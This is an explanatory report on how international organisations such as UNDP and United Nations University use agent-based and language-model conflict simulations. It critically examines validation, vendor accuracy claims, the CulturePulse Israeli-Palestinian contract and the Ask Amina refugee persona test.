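# AI simulations of political conflict in international organisations: validation, oversight and accountability

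## What conflict simulations are and who uses them

A conflict simulation is a computer model of how people, groups or governments in a conflict might act, step by step, under conditions that the user chooses. A user might set up a ceasefire negotiation, change one clause in the draft agreement, and see whether the simulated parties still sign. Social scientists have built such models for decades, and the newest run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. More recently, some international organisations have begun to buy or build simulations. An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty or similar agreement, such as the United Nations, the World Bank, the African Union or NATO.

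Conflict simulation software is attractive because it offers a substitute for experiments that nobody can run. A mediator cannot hold the same peace talks twice, and no one will send peacekeepers to a random half of a country's districts to measure their effect. How well the software substitutes for an experiment depends on the tool and what the user wants from it. Few cases have been published, and most are pilots, research software or teaching aids.

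### Three kinds of tool

Officials and vendors tend to discuss three kinds of software together: agent-based models, language-model simulations and statistical conflict forecasts. Forecasts are not simulations, but they compete for the same budgets and appear in the same briefings.

In an agent-based model, many software agents follow written rules, and their interactions produce the overall result. An agent can stand for a person, a household, a militia or a ministry. A household's rule might be as simple as "flee if three neighbouring households have fled". A refugee wave occurs in the model only if many such small decisions produce one, since it isn't written into the program. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a review of how researchers combine the two, treats this bottom-up quality as the method's main characteristic.

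A language-model simulation replaces the written rule with a large language model. The program gives the model a description of the agent and of what has happened so far, and the model generates the agent's next action in ordinary language. This is now the standard way of combining the two technologies. Of the 22 published studies in the review, 20 used language models in building the simulation itself, mostly to control the agents.

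Replacing written rules with a language model makes it hard to trace why a simulated actor responded one way rather than another. Anyone who can read code can find the line in a written rule that made the household flee, but a language model contains no such line. The model can, however, handle matters that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as an insult in a speech, a face-saving formula or an unwritten norm about who speaks first.

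A conflict forecast is a probability or expected number, such as deaths in a country next month, that people can later compare with events. Forecasting software finds patterns that linked past conditions to past violence and projects them forward. It does not need simulated agents and does not describe who does what to whom. VIEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, and the European Union's Global Conflict Risk Index are both forecasting tools.

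A forecasting system's track record is no evidence that a conflict simulator works, even if the same company sells both in one package. People group the two kinds of tool together, which is reasonable in that one UN office may well want both. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, surveys early-warning forecasts, mediation aids and conflict simulators together. *How artificial intelligence can support peace* (Hegre, 2026) presents forecasting and scenario modelling as two ways of informing the same decisions.

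### One time step in an agent-based model

The best-known example can be worked out by hand. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. Thresholds differ because some people have more to gain or fear arrest more than others, and the risk of arrest falls as more people riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if no one else does, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99.

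That list of 100 thresholds is the initial data. In each time step, every agent observes how many people were rioting at the end of the previous step (the interaction) and joins if that number is at least as high as its own threshold (the decision). The program then updates its record of who is rioting (the new state), counts the rioters (the aggregate output) and begins the next step.

In step one, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. In step two, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. In step three, the person with threshold 2 sees two rioters and joins, and after 100 steps everyone in the square is rioting.

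If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the crowd's average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. The instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

Granovetter's formula covers both cases. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

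r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when r = F(r). The same formula works with head counts. In the original crowd, the number of people with a threshold of n or less is always n + 1, so the count climbs by one at every step until it runs out of people. In the altered crowd, the number with a threshold of 1 or less is exactly 1, so the count reaches 1 and stays there.

Granovetter took this as a warning against inferring motives from outcomes. A newspaper would report the full riot as the work of radicals and the broken window as the work of one troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical. A political analyst who concludes from a quiet capital that its residents are content is making the same mistake.

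A further problem with relying on a simulation is that no survey can measure exactly how many others must be rioting before a given person joins in. If the outcome depends on a difference of one person in that number, the modeller is in effect guessing the outcome, however good the rest of the data.

There is a good reply to this, at least in part. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, pointed out that Granovetter's agents are implausibly exact: each one knows precisely when its threshold has been met and will wait forever until then. They gave the agents a little randomness instead, and also let rioters drop out again. An agent with threshold T that sees L percent of the crowd rioting joins with probability

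p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a larger m means more exact behaviour. At m = 0.2, one of their two main settings, agents depart from the strict rule about 3 percent of the time on average. That is enough to matter. In the altered crowd, a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter now has a 45 percent chance of joining at each step, so the gap that stopped the riot no longer stops it for long. Macy and Evtushenko found that most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model vanished.

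This does not make riots predictable, and they did not claim that it did. They also found that the same randomness can set off an uprising in a crowd that had seemed to have too few instigators, which they offer as a possible explanation for surprises like the Arab Spring. Both papers study artificial crowds, and together they show that a model's sensitivity to tiny inputs can depend on how erratic it assumes people are, an assumption a buyer would probably never think to ask about.

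### One time step in a language-model simulation

One example is Concordia, a free software library from Google DeepMind that the UN's own tool uses. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes its design, which is borrowed from tabletop role-playing games. Ordinary agents play the characters, and a special agent called the Game Master simulates the world around them.

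In an invented example, a government negotiator and a rebel commander argue over a blocked road. The initial data is mostly text: a premise, and a name, a goal and some memories for each agent. The builder also picks a few quantities for the Game Master to track, such as the number of aid trucks that got through and the number of prisoners still held. Concordia calls these grounded variables.

To produce the commander's decision, the program searches the commander's memories for whatever bears on the moment and condenses it into a short text about the situation, the commander's character and any current plan. It sends this text to the language model and asks what the commander does next. Underneath lies a theory from political science that people act as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation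 like this? Vezhnevets and colleagues write the step as

a_t ~ p( · | f(z_t))

Here z_t is the set of condensed statements at time t, f arranges them into a prompt, and p is the language model's probability distribution over possible replies. The sign ~ means that the program draws the action a_t at random from that distribution, so two runs of the same set-up can produce different stories.

Suppose the reply is that the commander offers to open the road in exchange for ten prisoners. The Game Master treats this only as an attempt. It uses the attempt and its own description of the world to generate the interaction, a statement of what actually happened. For example, the negotiator might have agreed to five prisoners, and the first trucks passed at dusk. The Game Master then updates the truck and prisoner counts, rejects anything impossible (an agent in an economic simulation cannot spend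 money it does not have), and sends each agent only what that agent could have seen. After the last step, the user has a transcript, the history of the tracked quantities and, if the design includes a questionnaire, the agents' answers.

In the usual set-up, a language model generates both the commander's actions and their consequences. If the commander opens the road, the Game Master generates the sentence describing whether this calms the town. Concordia lets builders use a conventional model for the consequences, such as a financial or physical one, but a trustworthy model of the politics of a besieged town would be hard to obtain.

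The small-input problem also arises with language models, which Vezhnevets and colleagues note are often quite sensitive to the exact wording of a prompt. It is harder to inspect here than in Granovetter's square, where one can list the thresholds and find the gap, because nobody can produce an equivalent list for a language model. Vezhnevets and colleagues also warn that researchers using such a simulation may end up studying stereotypes of a group instead of its members' actual experience, and that the problem may be worse for minorities, who are often the people a conflict is about.

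### Predicting, comparing and discussing

Models have many uses besides prediction, though people who commission them often assume that prediction is the point. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, a short lecture by a leading agent-based modeller, lists sixteen, including training practitioners and finding out which data to collect. He illustrates the difference between explanation and prediction with plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but cannot predict when the next one will happen. Three uses matter most for an international organisation, and they require quite different evidence.

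The evidence that a model can predict conflict is a record of predictions, made in advance, that proved more accurate than a baseline, meaning a simple rule such as "next month will be like this month". A model can be wrong about why people fight and still be useful if its predictions are consistently accurate.

Comparing options means estimating what would follow from each of several actions, most of which nobody will ever take. Simulations seem well suited to this, but their comparisons are harder to validate than forecasts because we can observe only the result of the option chosen. A good forecasting record is not enough. Peacekeepers usually go where the violence is, so a statistical model may learn that peacekeepers and deaths occur together, forecast deaths quite well on that basis, and give a terrible answer about what would happen if the peacekeepers left. A model that overestimates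 deaths by a third under every option may still rank the options correctly, so validation needs to check the estimated differences between options. Vezhnevets and colleagues say that testing a model's claim about an intervention really calls for a real-life experiment, or a natural experiment that is not already in the language model's training data. They accept that this is often difficult, unethical or impossible.

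Granovetter's square shows how much that difference can matter. A mediator might be able to make only one person slightly more cautious, raising that person's threshold by one. Choosing the person with threshold 1 would leave one rioter, choosing the person with threshold 50 would leave 50, and choosing the person with threshold 99 would leave 99. The model ranks these options correctly, provided that someone already knows each person's threshold.

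The most modest use of a conflict simulation is to prompt discussion. A team runs a scenario, argues about whether a rebel commander would really say what the simulated one said, and notices an assumption it had been making. Epstein writes that models can "discipline the dialogue about options" but do not remove the need for judgment. A model can be wrong and still serve this purpose if people can see and dispute its assumptions, and it helps if someone in the room knows the conflict well enough to do so. The standard is lower than for other uses, but the model still has to meet one, because a vivid story can push a discussion in a bad direction as easily as a good one.

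Problems arise when a result produced for one purpose is used for another. For example, someone summarises a workshop transcript in a briefing note, others cut the caveats as they pass the note up, and a senior official reads that "the simulation found" the rebels would accept. Using the result this way requires very different evidence, even though the software hasn't changed.

How much that matters depends on what the result goes on to influence. A use is high-stakes because of its consequences, whatever the sophistication of the tool, and four kinds of decision clearly qualify:

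- Mediation strategy. A mediator who drops a proposal because simulated parties rejected it may never learn that the real ones would have taken it.
- Deployment of peacekeepers. Troops sent to one district are missing from another.
- Aid allocation. A mistaken ranking means that some people get less food or medicine than they should have.
- Public warnings. A warning can make people flee or an armed group strike first, and a false one makes the next one easier to ignore.

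The stakes are low when the same program is used in a classroom. Vezhnevets and colleagues similarly would accept weaker evidence for a model used only to steer further research than for one used to guide decisions with real consequences.

### Who uses what

The UN body closest to this work is the Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs, which supports mediation and conflict prevention. In January 2020 it set up an Innovation Cell to try out new technology. (Mathen and Sharma call the cell "former", but the department's website presents it as current.) Most of the tools in use there are not simulations. UN DPPA describes a platform on which senior officials consult up to 1,000 people at once in their own languages and dialects, a search engine for governments' press releases, and a satellite-data service that tracks rainfall, temperature and soil moisture in regions at risk. Mathen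 and Sharma report that the department has used the consultation platforms in Libya and Yemen. In those dialogues the AI sorts the opinions of real people rather than inventing participants, as a simulation does.

The cell also runs foresight exercises for UN missions using what it calls computer-assisted methods, a term that could cover many techniques. The department's public description of its work mentions no agent-based or language-model simulation of a conflict.

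Public showcases suggest a similar picture elsewhere in the UN system. Digital Watch's *AI in practice across the UN system* reports on an event that presented eight AI projects from different UN bodies, none of which simulated a conflict. The projects included software that maps buildings from the air, a health chatbot for young people in India, a system that profiles donors and a tool that transcribes meetings. This is weak evidence about what other UN bodies are doing, because the projects were chosen for a one-hour event by a hub with more than 50 member entities.

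At least one UN agency, the UN Development Programme, has paid the company CulturePulse to simulate the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

In May 2026, United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, introduced the Concordia Simulation Builder, a web form for running simulations with Google DeepMind's library. The user enters a premise, gives each agent a name, a goal and some memories, chooses a language model and presses run. Without the Builder, according to United Nations University's *Democratizing Generative Agent-Based Simulation for Sustainable Development Goals*, a scenario with four agents takes around 350 lines of code, and one with seven agents and detailed memories takes 1,000 or more. The university has also made simulated personas, which are single language-model characters that answer as, for example, a refugee might.

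The Builder comes with 38 ready-made scenarios. In one, Russia and Ukraine negotiate with a UN mediator over 20 steps, using two agents. Two agents are too few to represent both governments and the mediator separately, let alone an army, a parliament or an ally, so the Game Master has to supply the actions of anyone without an agent, or they are left out. In another scenario, three agents try out a back-channel deal before a formal UN session. In a third, four agents form a state out of anarchy in 25 steps.

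When a run ends, the Builder provides charts, a full log and an AI-written analysis with recommendations. It can also use a language model to extract from the log how the tracked quantities changed during the run. A language model may therefore produce the parties' behaviour, its consequences, the measurements and the advice, with no outside information added after the first screen.

The documentation describes a reliability check in which users can repeat a scenario up to 50 times for each combination of settings. For designs with a questionnaire, the software then calculates an intraclass correlation, a score that approaches 1 when the answers are stable from run to run. United Nations University correctly describes this as a measure of consistency, since simulated negotiators who gave the same wrong answers in every run would also score very well.

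In its promotional material, the university goes further. It offers the Builder to leaders as a way to explore decisions before making them, and to policymakers as "policy wind-tunneling", a way to test interventions that it says allows "evidence-based policymaking without real-world risk". Engineers trust wind tunnels because they have compared the results with aircraft in flight, but the university's announcements include no such comparison for the peace scenarios. The university also says the Builder differs from "black box" AI because users can share their settings and rerun each other's scenarios. This is an advantage because colleagues can repeat a result, but it doesn't show them why the language model produced it.

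The public record documents a research and teaching tool. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announces the release of the code after a conference presentation in Porto, credits a single developer, Ng Chong, and invites researchers and teachers to contribute scenarios. It names no mission or agency that has used the Builder to make a decision. Anyone can now download the Builder, so a desk officer could be using it to make decisions without any announcement.

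Outside the international organisations, the example that comes up most often is the Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. According to Mathen and Sharma, its builders used software from Scale AI, material from a strategy game that 45 experts played, and data on 375 past ceasefire agreements. Users can try out different terms on territory, justice or security. Mathen and Sharma call it a sandbox for refining strategies, which seems about right and makes it closer to a tool for discussion than one for prediction.

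There is little public information about conflict simulations at the other large organisations. The African Union's continental AI strategy, adopted in 2024, mentions peace and security, but it is only a policy document. The European Union's conflict risk index is a forecast, not a simulation. Mathen and Sharma's list of multilateral institutions covers the UN, the African Union, an OECD partnership and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It omits the European Union, the World Bank and NATO, so it does not show whether any of them runs conflict simulations internally. NATO, as a military alliance, would have particular reasons not to publicise any it runs.

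## The UNDP contract to model the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

The best-documented purchase of a conflict simulation by an international organisation is a small contract from August 2023, when the UN Development Programme (UNDP) hired the company CulturePulse to model the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A UNDP spokesperson quoted in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) said the contract was worth $113,000 and ended in December 2023. UNDP and CulturePulse have since given accounts of the work that are hard to reconcile, and much of what the public knows about it comes from people with a commercial interest.

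### CulturePulse before the contract

Four months before UNDP hired it, CulturePulse was mostly pitching to advertisers. AIN.Capital (2023), a news site that covers start-ups from Central and Eastern Europe, profiled CulturePulse's platform that April. Customers could test an advertisement on a "digital twin" of their audience, a simulated population meant to react as the real one would. A subscription covering up to 200 texts cost $99 a month. Besides its founders, the company had two developers, five data scientists and a couple of marketers, and it was looking for a director to support government contracts.

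Two of CulturePulse's founders, Justin Lane and LeRon Shults, came from academic research, and Lane told AIN.Capital that they had spent most of a decade developing the technology for research projects. The best known of these is a model of Northern Ireland, which the company built with the Woolf Institute, a British interfaith charity. In Leonard's *New A.I. research finds the Good Friday Agreement failed to address underlying issues*, Lane said the model drew on more than 50 million articles from GDELT, a huge database of news coverage, which the software distilled into 80 aspects of culture, psychology and morality.

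The company calls its method multi-agent artificial intelligence. According to UNDP's *Simulating Sustainable Societies* (2024), a background paper on the Woolf Institute's project, the agents follow behavioural rules that allow for emotion, beliefs, norms, cultural identity and political ideology. The method is therefore a form of agent-based modelling with unusually elaborate agents, which are closer to the rioters in Granovetter's model than to the language-model negotiators in Concordia.

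*Employing Multi-Agent AI to Model Conflict and Cooperation in Northern Ireland* (O'Lone, Gantley and colleagues, 2024) reports that fairness and sadness were the leading drivers of cooperation in the model, while the main drivers of conflict were related to anxiety and perceived moral authority. Lane and Shults are two of the four authors, so this is the developers' own account. The paper attributes these drivers to the model. In publicity a year earlier, Leonard went further, presenting anxiety and fairness as the forces driving conflict and reconciliation in Northern Ireland itself, and adding that the population wanted neither forgiveness nor revenge.

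News articles are evidence of what journalists wrote. Inferring what people in Belfast feel from them takes a further argument, and some computer scientists think no such argument can work. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that reading people's inner feelings out of language is "pseudoscience", because detecting a marker of emotion is not the same as detecting the emotion. A modeller could reply that the simulation needs only a rough average for each community, which surveys or interviews could check. UNDP describes the wider project as combining media analysis with interviews. How far the result should be trusted depends heavily on whether the interviews were used to correct the news data.

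O'Lone, the project's lead researcher, also stressed to Leonard how important it was for Parliament to pass a bill on the legacy of the conflict. The reported findings include no test of anything in that bill. The recommendation may have been good, but it came from the researcher's judgment rather than from the simulation.

The same project also covered the Balkans and South Sudan, and UNDP credits the models with identifying the main drivers of conflict and cooperation in all three places. According to the paper, though, such tools can help only if the people concerned take part in building them and the models are "empirically validated", meaning checked against real data.

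Lane has at times described the model's purpose modestly. In an undated interview for The Recursive's *Can AI Help Us Stop World Conflicts?*, a report on the Bosnian part of the project, Lane presented the model as a way for governments to test policies, not to replace fieldwork. Lane also recalled earlier work on the Greek island of Lesbos, which aimed to ease the settlement of Syrian refugees, and concluded from it that improving one thing always sacrifices another. But much of the interview is about a different kind of product, which scans news and social media to see whether a place is "heating up" or "cooling down". By this point CulturePulse was offering a message tester, a monitoring service and a simulator.

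### The planned model

Most public information about the plan to model the Israeli-Palestinian conflict comes from one interview that Lane and Shults gave to WIRED, published in November 2023. Greek Reporter (2023) summarised it at length, and Digital Watch's *UN hires an AI company to analyse the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* gave much the same account, so the articles have roughly one source, the founders themselves.

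The two travelled to the West Bank in September 2023 as part of the contract. An Israeli soldier with a rifle stopped their taxi because the driver had crossed a line he was not supposed to cross. On October 7, Hamas attacked Israel and the war began.

The model was eventually to contain one agent for each of the roughly 15 million people in Israel and the Palestinian territories. According to Greek Reporter, each agent could have more than 80 attributes, including anger, anxiety, family, finances and racism, as well as religious beliefs and moral values resembling those of its real counterpart. UN staff would change conditions such as the state of the economy or the level of security measures and watch how the simulated society responded. Shults called the model a laboratory for experiments that nobody could ethically run on real people.

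Fifteen million agents with 80 attributes each require 1.2 billion values. Nobody has measured these, so the program would have to assign them statistically, presumably from census data, surveys and text. The simulation would therefore contain very little information about any actual Israeli or Palestinian, although some of the coverage described it as a virtual copy of every one of them. At $113,000, the contract came to less than one cent per simulated person. This low price does not count against the method, because software can generate agents cheaply once it has the statistics.

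The number of agents is also weak evidence of a simulation's quality. Adding millions more people with guessed thresholds would not have made Granovetter's riot any easier to predict.

Shults, one of the founders, told WIRED that the model was there to give insight into "implementing policies and communication strategies", and that anyone who described the project as a way to end the conflict would deserve an eye-roll. Lane, another founder, thought no single AI system could ever solve a problem this complex, but that a digital twin could be used "to explore the potential solutions that are there".

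These caveats are sensible, but a vendor that says it cannot solve a conflict still has the difficult task of showing that its model correctly predicts the effects of a curfew or a wage subsidy.

### The 95 percent claim

According to Greek Reporter, Lane and Shults said that the model's forecasts were over 95 percent accurate, expressed as a correlation with real-world results.

The 95 percent figure predates the contract. In April 2023 AIN.Capital credited the marketing platform with over 95 percent accuracy "across more than 80 languages". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism later quoted one of the founders claiming 95 percent accuracy in "managing future outcomes by predicting human behaviour". The AIN.Capital version sounds like a score for classifying text, the version described above is a correlation, and the founder's version could mean almost anything. An accuracy percentage is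 close to meaningless unless readers know what the model predicted, over what period and against which baseline, and these reports include none of that information.

The number may be a genuine result from some test, but it can hardly be a result for the finished Israeli-Palestinian model, because CulturePulse was still building that model when the founders cited the number. A buyer could easily miss this, because the number appeared in an article about Israel and Gaza, directly after a description of what the UN would be able to do with the tool.

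### Two accounts of what happened next

When the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked UNDP about the project in 2024, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had engaged CulturePulse for "a set of services" but denied that it had used the company's technology. The spokesperson described the work as an exploratory exercise to model the factors influencing conflict and cooperation between Israelis and Palestinians, and said the analysis did not progress because of the war. The reporters found no record of the project, called the Palestine-Israel Virtual Outlook Tool, on UNDP's transparency portal. CulturePulse did not answer their repeated requests to discuss its products.

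UNDP's reply is a little odd, because CulturePulse's business is its technology and it isn't obvious what else an agency would hire it for if the aim was to create a model. The founders may have held meetings and written up a design, with the war beginning before anyone ran any software. The company may have run the software on its own computers, without UNDP ever using it. Or the spokesperson may have meant only that UNDP did not rely on the technology in its work. All three explanations are consistent with the reply, and UNDP has not publicly said which is right.

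The contract could also be missing from the portal for a mundane reason, such as being funded from a larger project's budget. Whether UNDP had to list the contract separately depends on its disclosure rules. Either way, someone who relied on the portal would not have learned that the tool existed.

The company's side has continued to present the project as an achievement. In February 2025, seven weeks after the Bureau's article, Rockaway Capital's *Rockaway Ventures Invests in CulturePulse* (2025) announced that the company had raised $1.5 million. It also listed the virtual model of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict among the projects in which CulturePulse's capabilities had "already proven effective", although, if UNDP is right, the analysis had stalled more than a year earlier.

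Lane has gone further on the website Mythos. On a page with a 2026 copyright date, he calls the model his platform's most ambitious demonstration and says the company built it for the United Nations with roughly 15 million agents. Another page on the site gives the model's purpose as evaluating "paths toward de-escalation". An undated speaker biography, ITAPA's *Justin E. Lane*, says the technology is "currently supporting decision-making" at organisations such as the United Nations. The biography is poor evidence that anyone at the UN uses the software, because it names no UN office, project or decision and speakers usually supply such text themselves.

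Lane's version is difficult to take literally because in early November 2023 CulturePulse still only hoped to create the 15 million agents eventually, and the contract ended the following month. Either the company finished the model in a few weeks, during a war that had overturned most of what the model was supposed to represent, or it continued after UNDP stopped paying, or "built" refers to a design or a partial version. Another UN body might have paid for the rest, but neither Lane nor Rockaway Capital names one.

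UNDP knows whether its staff used the technology, and CulturePulse knows what is on its servers, but both have an interest in how the project is described. UNDP has a reason to distance itself from a project that attracted mocking headlines, and CulturePulse has a reason to describe a prototype as a product. The company could own a large working model that UNDP never used, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

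CulturePulse also had a separate contract for Bosnia and Herzegovina, and its outcome is even harder to trace. The Recursive discusses Bosnia as a use case in the two-year project on forgiveness but mentions no tool delivered to a UN office. UNDP's *Bridges of Trust* describes more recent work on social cohesion in Bosnia, which has Danish funding and a different partner, the Centre for Sustainable Peace and Democratic Development. A country office can run several projects with several partners, so this does not show that UNDP dropped CulturePulse in favour of the Centre.

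### What an outsider can establish

The terms of reference, whatever CulturePulse delivered, and any note in which UNDP accepted or rejected it would probably settle most of what remains unclear. Without these documents, an outsider can't establish much more than is set out here.

- Purpose. Both sides describe an attempt to understand the conflict, and neither says that the model was supposed to resolve it. It is unclear whether UNDP wanted a study of causes, as its spokesperson suggested, or a tool for comparing policies, as the founders did.
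- Inputs. The founders named some of the attributes and visited the West Bank. They did not publicly specify the news sources, surveys or interviews behind the attributes, or how well these covered Palestinians. That is a practical worry. Project Didi, an Israeli start-up that looks for promising moments to make peace, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that its Palestinian model was not yet in use, because language models handle Hebrew better than Arabic and Palestinian media had yielded less data.
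- Tests. There is the 95 percent figure, which comes without a method and predates the contract. No published test of the Israeli-Palestinian model accompanies it.
- Results. UNDP says that the analysis did not progress. The company's later descriptions give the number of agents and attributes but no finding, not even an unsurprising one.
- Use. UNDP denies having used the technology, and no public record connects the model to a decision by UNDP or any other part of the UN. An outsider cannot rule out that someone saw a demonstration and remembered it.

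## Deciding whether a simulation should be commissioned

UNDP has never made clear whether it hired CulturePulse to study the causes of a conflict or to build a tool for comparing policies. An office that doesn't decide between these purposes can't judge later whether it spent its money well. Before commissioning a simulation, an office should write down the question the model is meant to answer, who will use the answer, and why a simpler method wouldn't be enough.

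### The question and the simpler method

A simulation needs a specific question to answer, such as "Are the two armed groups more likely to attend talks if the envoy offers a local ceasefire first?" Unlike a request to "model the conflict", this question specifies the options, the person who will choose between them and an outcome that someone could observe. The office can then ask the envoy what she would do after each possible answer. If she would do the same thing whatever the answer, there is no reason to commission the simulation.

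An answer that could change her plan may still not be worth having. Suppose she thinks option A is better than option B with probability p, and a model picks the better option with probability q. The model picks B. Either B really is better and the model is right, which has probability (1 − p)q, or A is better and the model is wrong, which has probability p(1 − q). The first is larger than the second only when

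q > p

so the envoy should switch only if the model is more reliable than her own judgment. A model that is right 70 percent of the time is useless to an envoy who is 80 percent sure. For one who is 60 percent sure, it raises the chance of choosing well from 60 to 70 percent.

This calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally bad and that the model's errors are unrelated to the envoy's. The second assumption is often false, because the model's builders probably used the same reports that she has read. Hardly anyone knows q for a what-if question, and a vendor's accuracy figure usually measures something else.

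The commissioning note should also name the last person who will read the result, since caveats can disappear as a result moves up the hierarchy.

Many questions can be answered more cheaply without a simulation. If the office wants to know what people in a camp need, it can ask them, by telephone if the road is closed. If it wants to know where violence will rise next month, it needs a forecast, and a simple baseline may be enough. To rehearse a negotiation with a commander, someone who has negotiated with him can play his part. A search tool can find what existing reports already contain. A simulation is most justified when the outcome depends on many actors reacting to one another and nobody can try the options on real people.

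UN offices can get some help with this decision from the *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) by the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, which brings together the heads of UN organisations. The report includes a questionnaire called PRISM for deciding which AI projects deserve priority, and criteria from the World Intellectual Property Organization for assessing the risks of commercial AI products. The Board warns that agencies working separately may pay twice for the same thing, so a buyer should first find out whether another agency already has a suitable tool.

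### Arguments for and against

Anyone who predicts that an offer will bring the rebels to the table is already using a model of the rebels, as Epstein argued in *Why Model?*. Because the model is in that person's head, colleagues can't inspect its assumptions or notice contradictions between them. To build a simulation, a team has to decide whether the rebel commander cares more about prisoners or the road, and whether his fighters would obey him if he signed an agreement. People who thought they agreed on these points may find that they don't. A team could get some of this benefit by working through the same questions on a whiteboard, without paying for a simulation.

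One argument for commissioning a simulation is that a mediator gets only one attempt at the real talks but can rehearse them fifty times. In United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, offers a further reason to use AI. Causes of war interact, so trade may reduce the risk of conflict between one pair of states and raise it between another. A complex model can represent these interactions, which an analyst with a checklist of risk factors will miss. However, Marwala is mostly discussing prediction, not rehearsal, and a model that can represent an interaction may still represent it wrongly.

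Speed matters most in an emergency. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 in West Africa, interviewing people was slow and dangerous, and aid workers who knew little about local attitudes to public health struggled to contain the disease. A simulation can run overnight, and again the next week when the situation has changed. Some advocates also hope simulations will bring absent people into the discussion. Albrecht (2025) argues in *AI agents in global governance* that global institutions have a "perspective deficit" because they seldom hear from people in conflict zones or from the very young and very old, and that virtual representatives could help fill it.

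Cost is a serious objection to commissioning a simulation, even when the software is cheap. The Concordia Simulation Builder is free, and UNDP's contract with CulturePulse was small. Most of the money goes on making the output trustworthy, which takes country specialists, translators, interviews and a proper test. Much of this work must be repeated when the conflict changes. A buyer can't assume that the vendor has already done it. Casper and colleagues indexed 67 deployed AI agent systems and found that fewer than 10 percent reported an external safety evaluation.

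Simulation can also distract from better work. Only the few people who speak an armed group's language and know its commanders can correct a model of the group, and working on the model leaves them less time to talk to those commanders. Real contact is slow and often fails, whereas a simulation always produces output that an organisation can show to a donor.

Political misuse is probably the most serious objection. Marwala warns that a prediction can stigmatise a country or help to justify an intervention. Whoever writes the premise of a simulation can strongly influence its result, and can quietly rerun it until the result suits them. An analyst's memo can be just as slanted, but its readers know that a person with opinions wrote it. A government may also stop trusting the UN as a mediator if it learns that a UN body has simulated the government's collapse, even as a training exercise.

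These objections have much less force when a small group uses a simulation to identify its own assumptions and then discards the output, but they apply fully if the group shares the output outside the group.

### Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla

Two simulated personas built in 2025 by United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research are a good test of whether a simulation is necessary. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes them in detail and prints the full test results. "Ask Amina" answers as a middle-aged refugee in the Metche camp in eastern Chad, where most people are Masalit who fled Darfur. "Ask Abdalla" answers as a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the Sudanese paramilitary group whose actions Human Rights Watch has called crimes against humanity.

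The team gave each persona a broad demographic profile and a separate collection of documents, and neither persona copies a real individual. Each collection held several dozen surveys, reports and articles by UN agencies, think tanks and aid groups, and about as many cultural items, such as folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums. Software from the company Novapersonas gathered and sorted this material. Albrecht calls the software an "anthropologist agent" because it is meant to study a population as an anthropologist would.

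The system answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the persona's collection for passages relevant to the user's question and passes them to an OpenAI language model, which writes a reply in character. HeyGen, a commercial service, delivers the reply through a talking video avatar. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a reporter recounts a chat in which Amina, a woman in a blue blazer, said she was "hanging in there" and had fled Sudan in June 2023.

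Albrecht proposed three uses for the personas, Amina and Abdalla. Relief workers would ask Amina what refugees need, negotiators would practise negotiating with Abdalla, and policymakers would have the two talk to see how a community might react to a plan. The first use requires accurate answers about a population. In the second, the persona can be wrong about many facts as long as negotiators don't learn bad habits from it. The third use poses a what-if question, and answers to those are the hardest to check.

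### Sixteen out of twenty

The researchers tested Amina with 20 questions based on four published sources that were not in its document collection. They counted a reply as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees or, when the source gave no such figure, its general finding. Amina got 16 right, or 80 percent. Albrecht concludes that such personas can represent real people's voices accurately, but describes the test as a small pilot and warns that Amina may answer the same question differently on another day.

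The paper does not compare Amina with a baseline, but the published answers make this possible. Twelve of the 20 questions call for a yes or a no, such as "Have you ever borrowed money?" and "Did you breastfeed your children?" Amina got eight of the twelve right, while a program that always answered "yes" would have got ten right.

Amina got all eight of the other questions right, but some were easy. When asked which of four dangers it had met on the way to Chad, it named three, including the most common one, and the researchers marked this correct. When asked whether education, nutrition or medical care was the biggest challenge facing children in the camp, it answered "education". The researchers accepted this because 83 percent of children had no access to school, but that figure doesn't show whether hunger was worse. They had already used the same figure for a different question.

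The four errors are more interesting than the score. Amina said it had been to school, but 77 percent of the women surveyed had not. It said its children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, but 54 percent of households said theirs had not. Both errors make the persona better educated than the typical refugee, perhaps because the software was trained on written text. The other two may not deserve to count as errors. Amina couldn't say whether it had anaemia or had been vaccinated against measles, and a real refugee might not know either.

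The surveys also match the persona poorly. Two of them, which account for seven of the 20 questions, date from 2021, before the war that Amina supposedly fled. The UN refugee agency's survey covered new arrivals at two border crossings in another province. Albrecht acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the language model was trained on the surveys, because the company does not fully disclose its training data.

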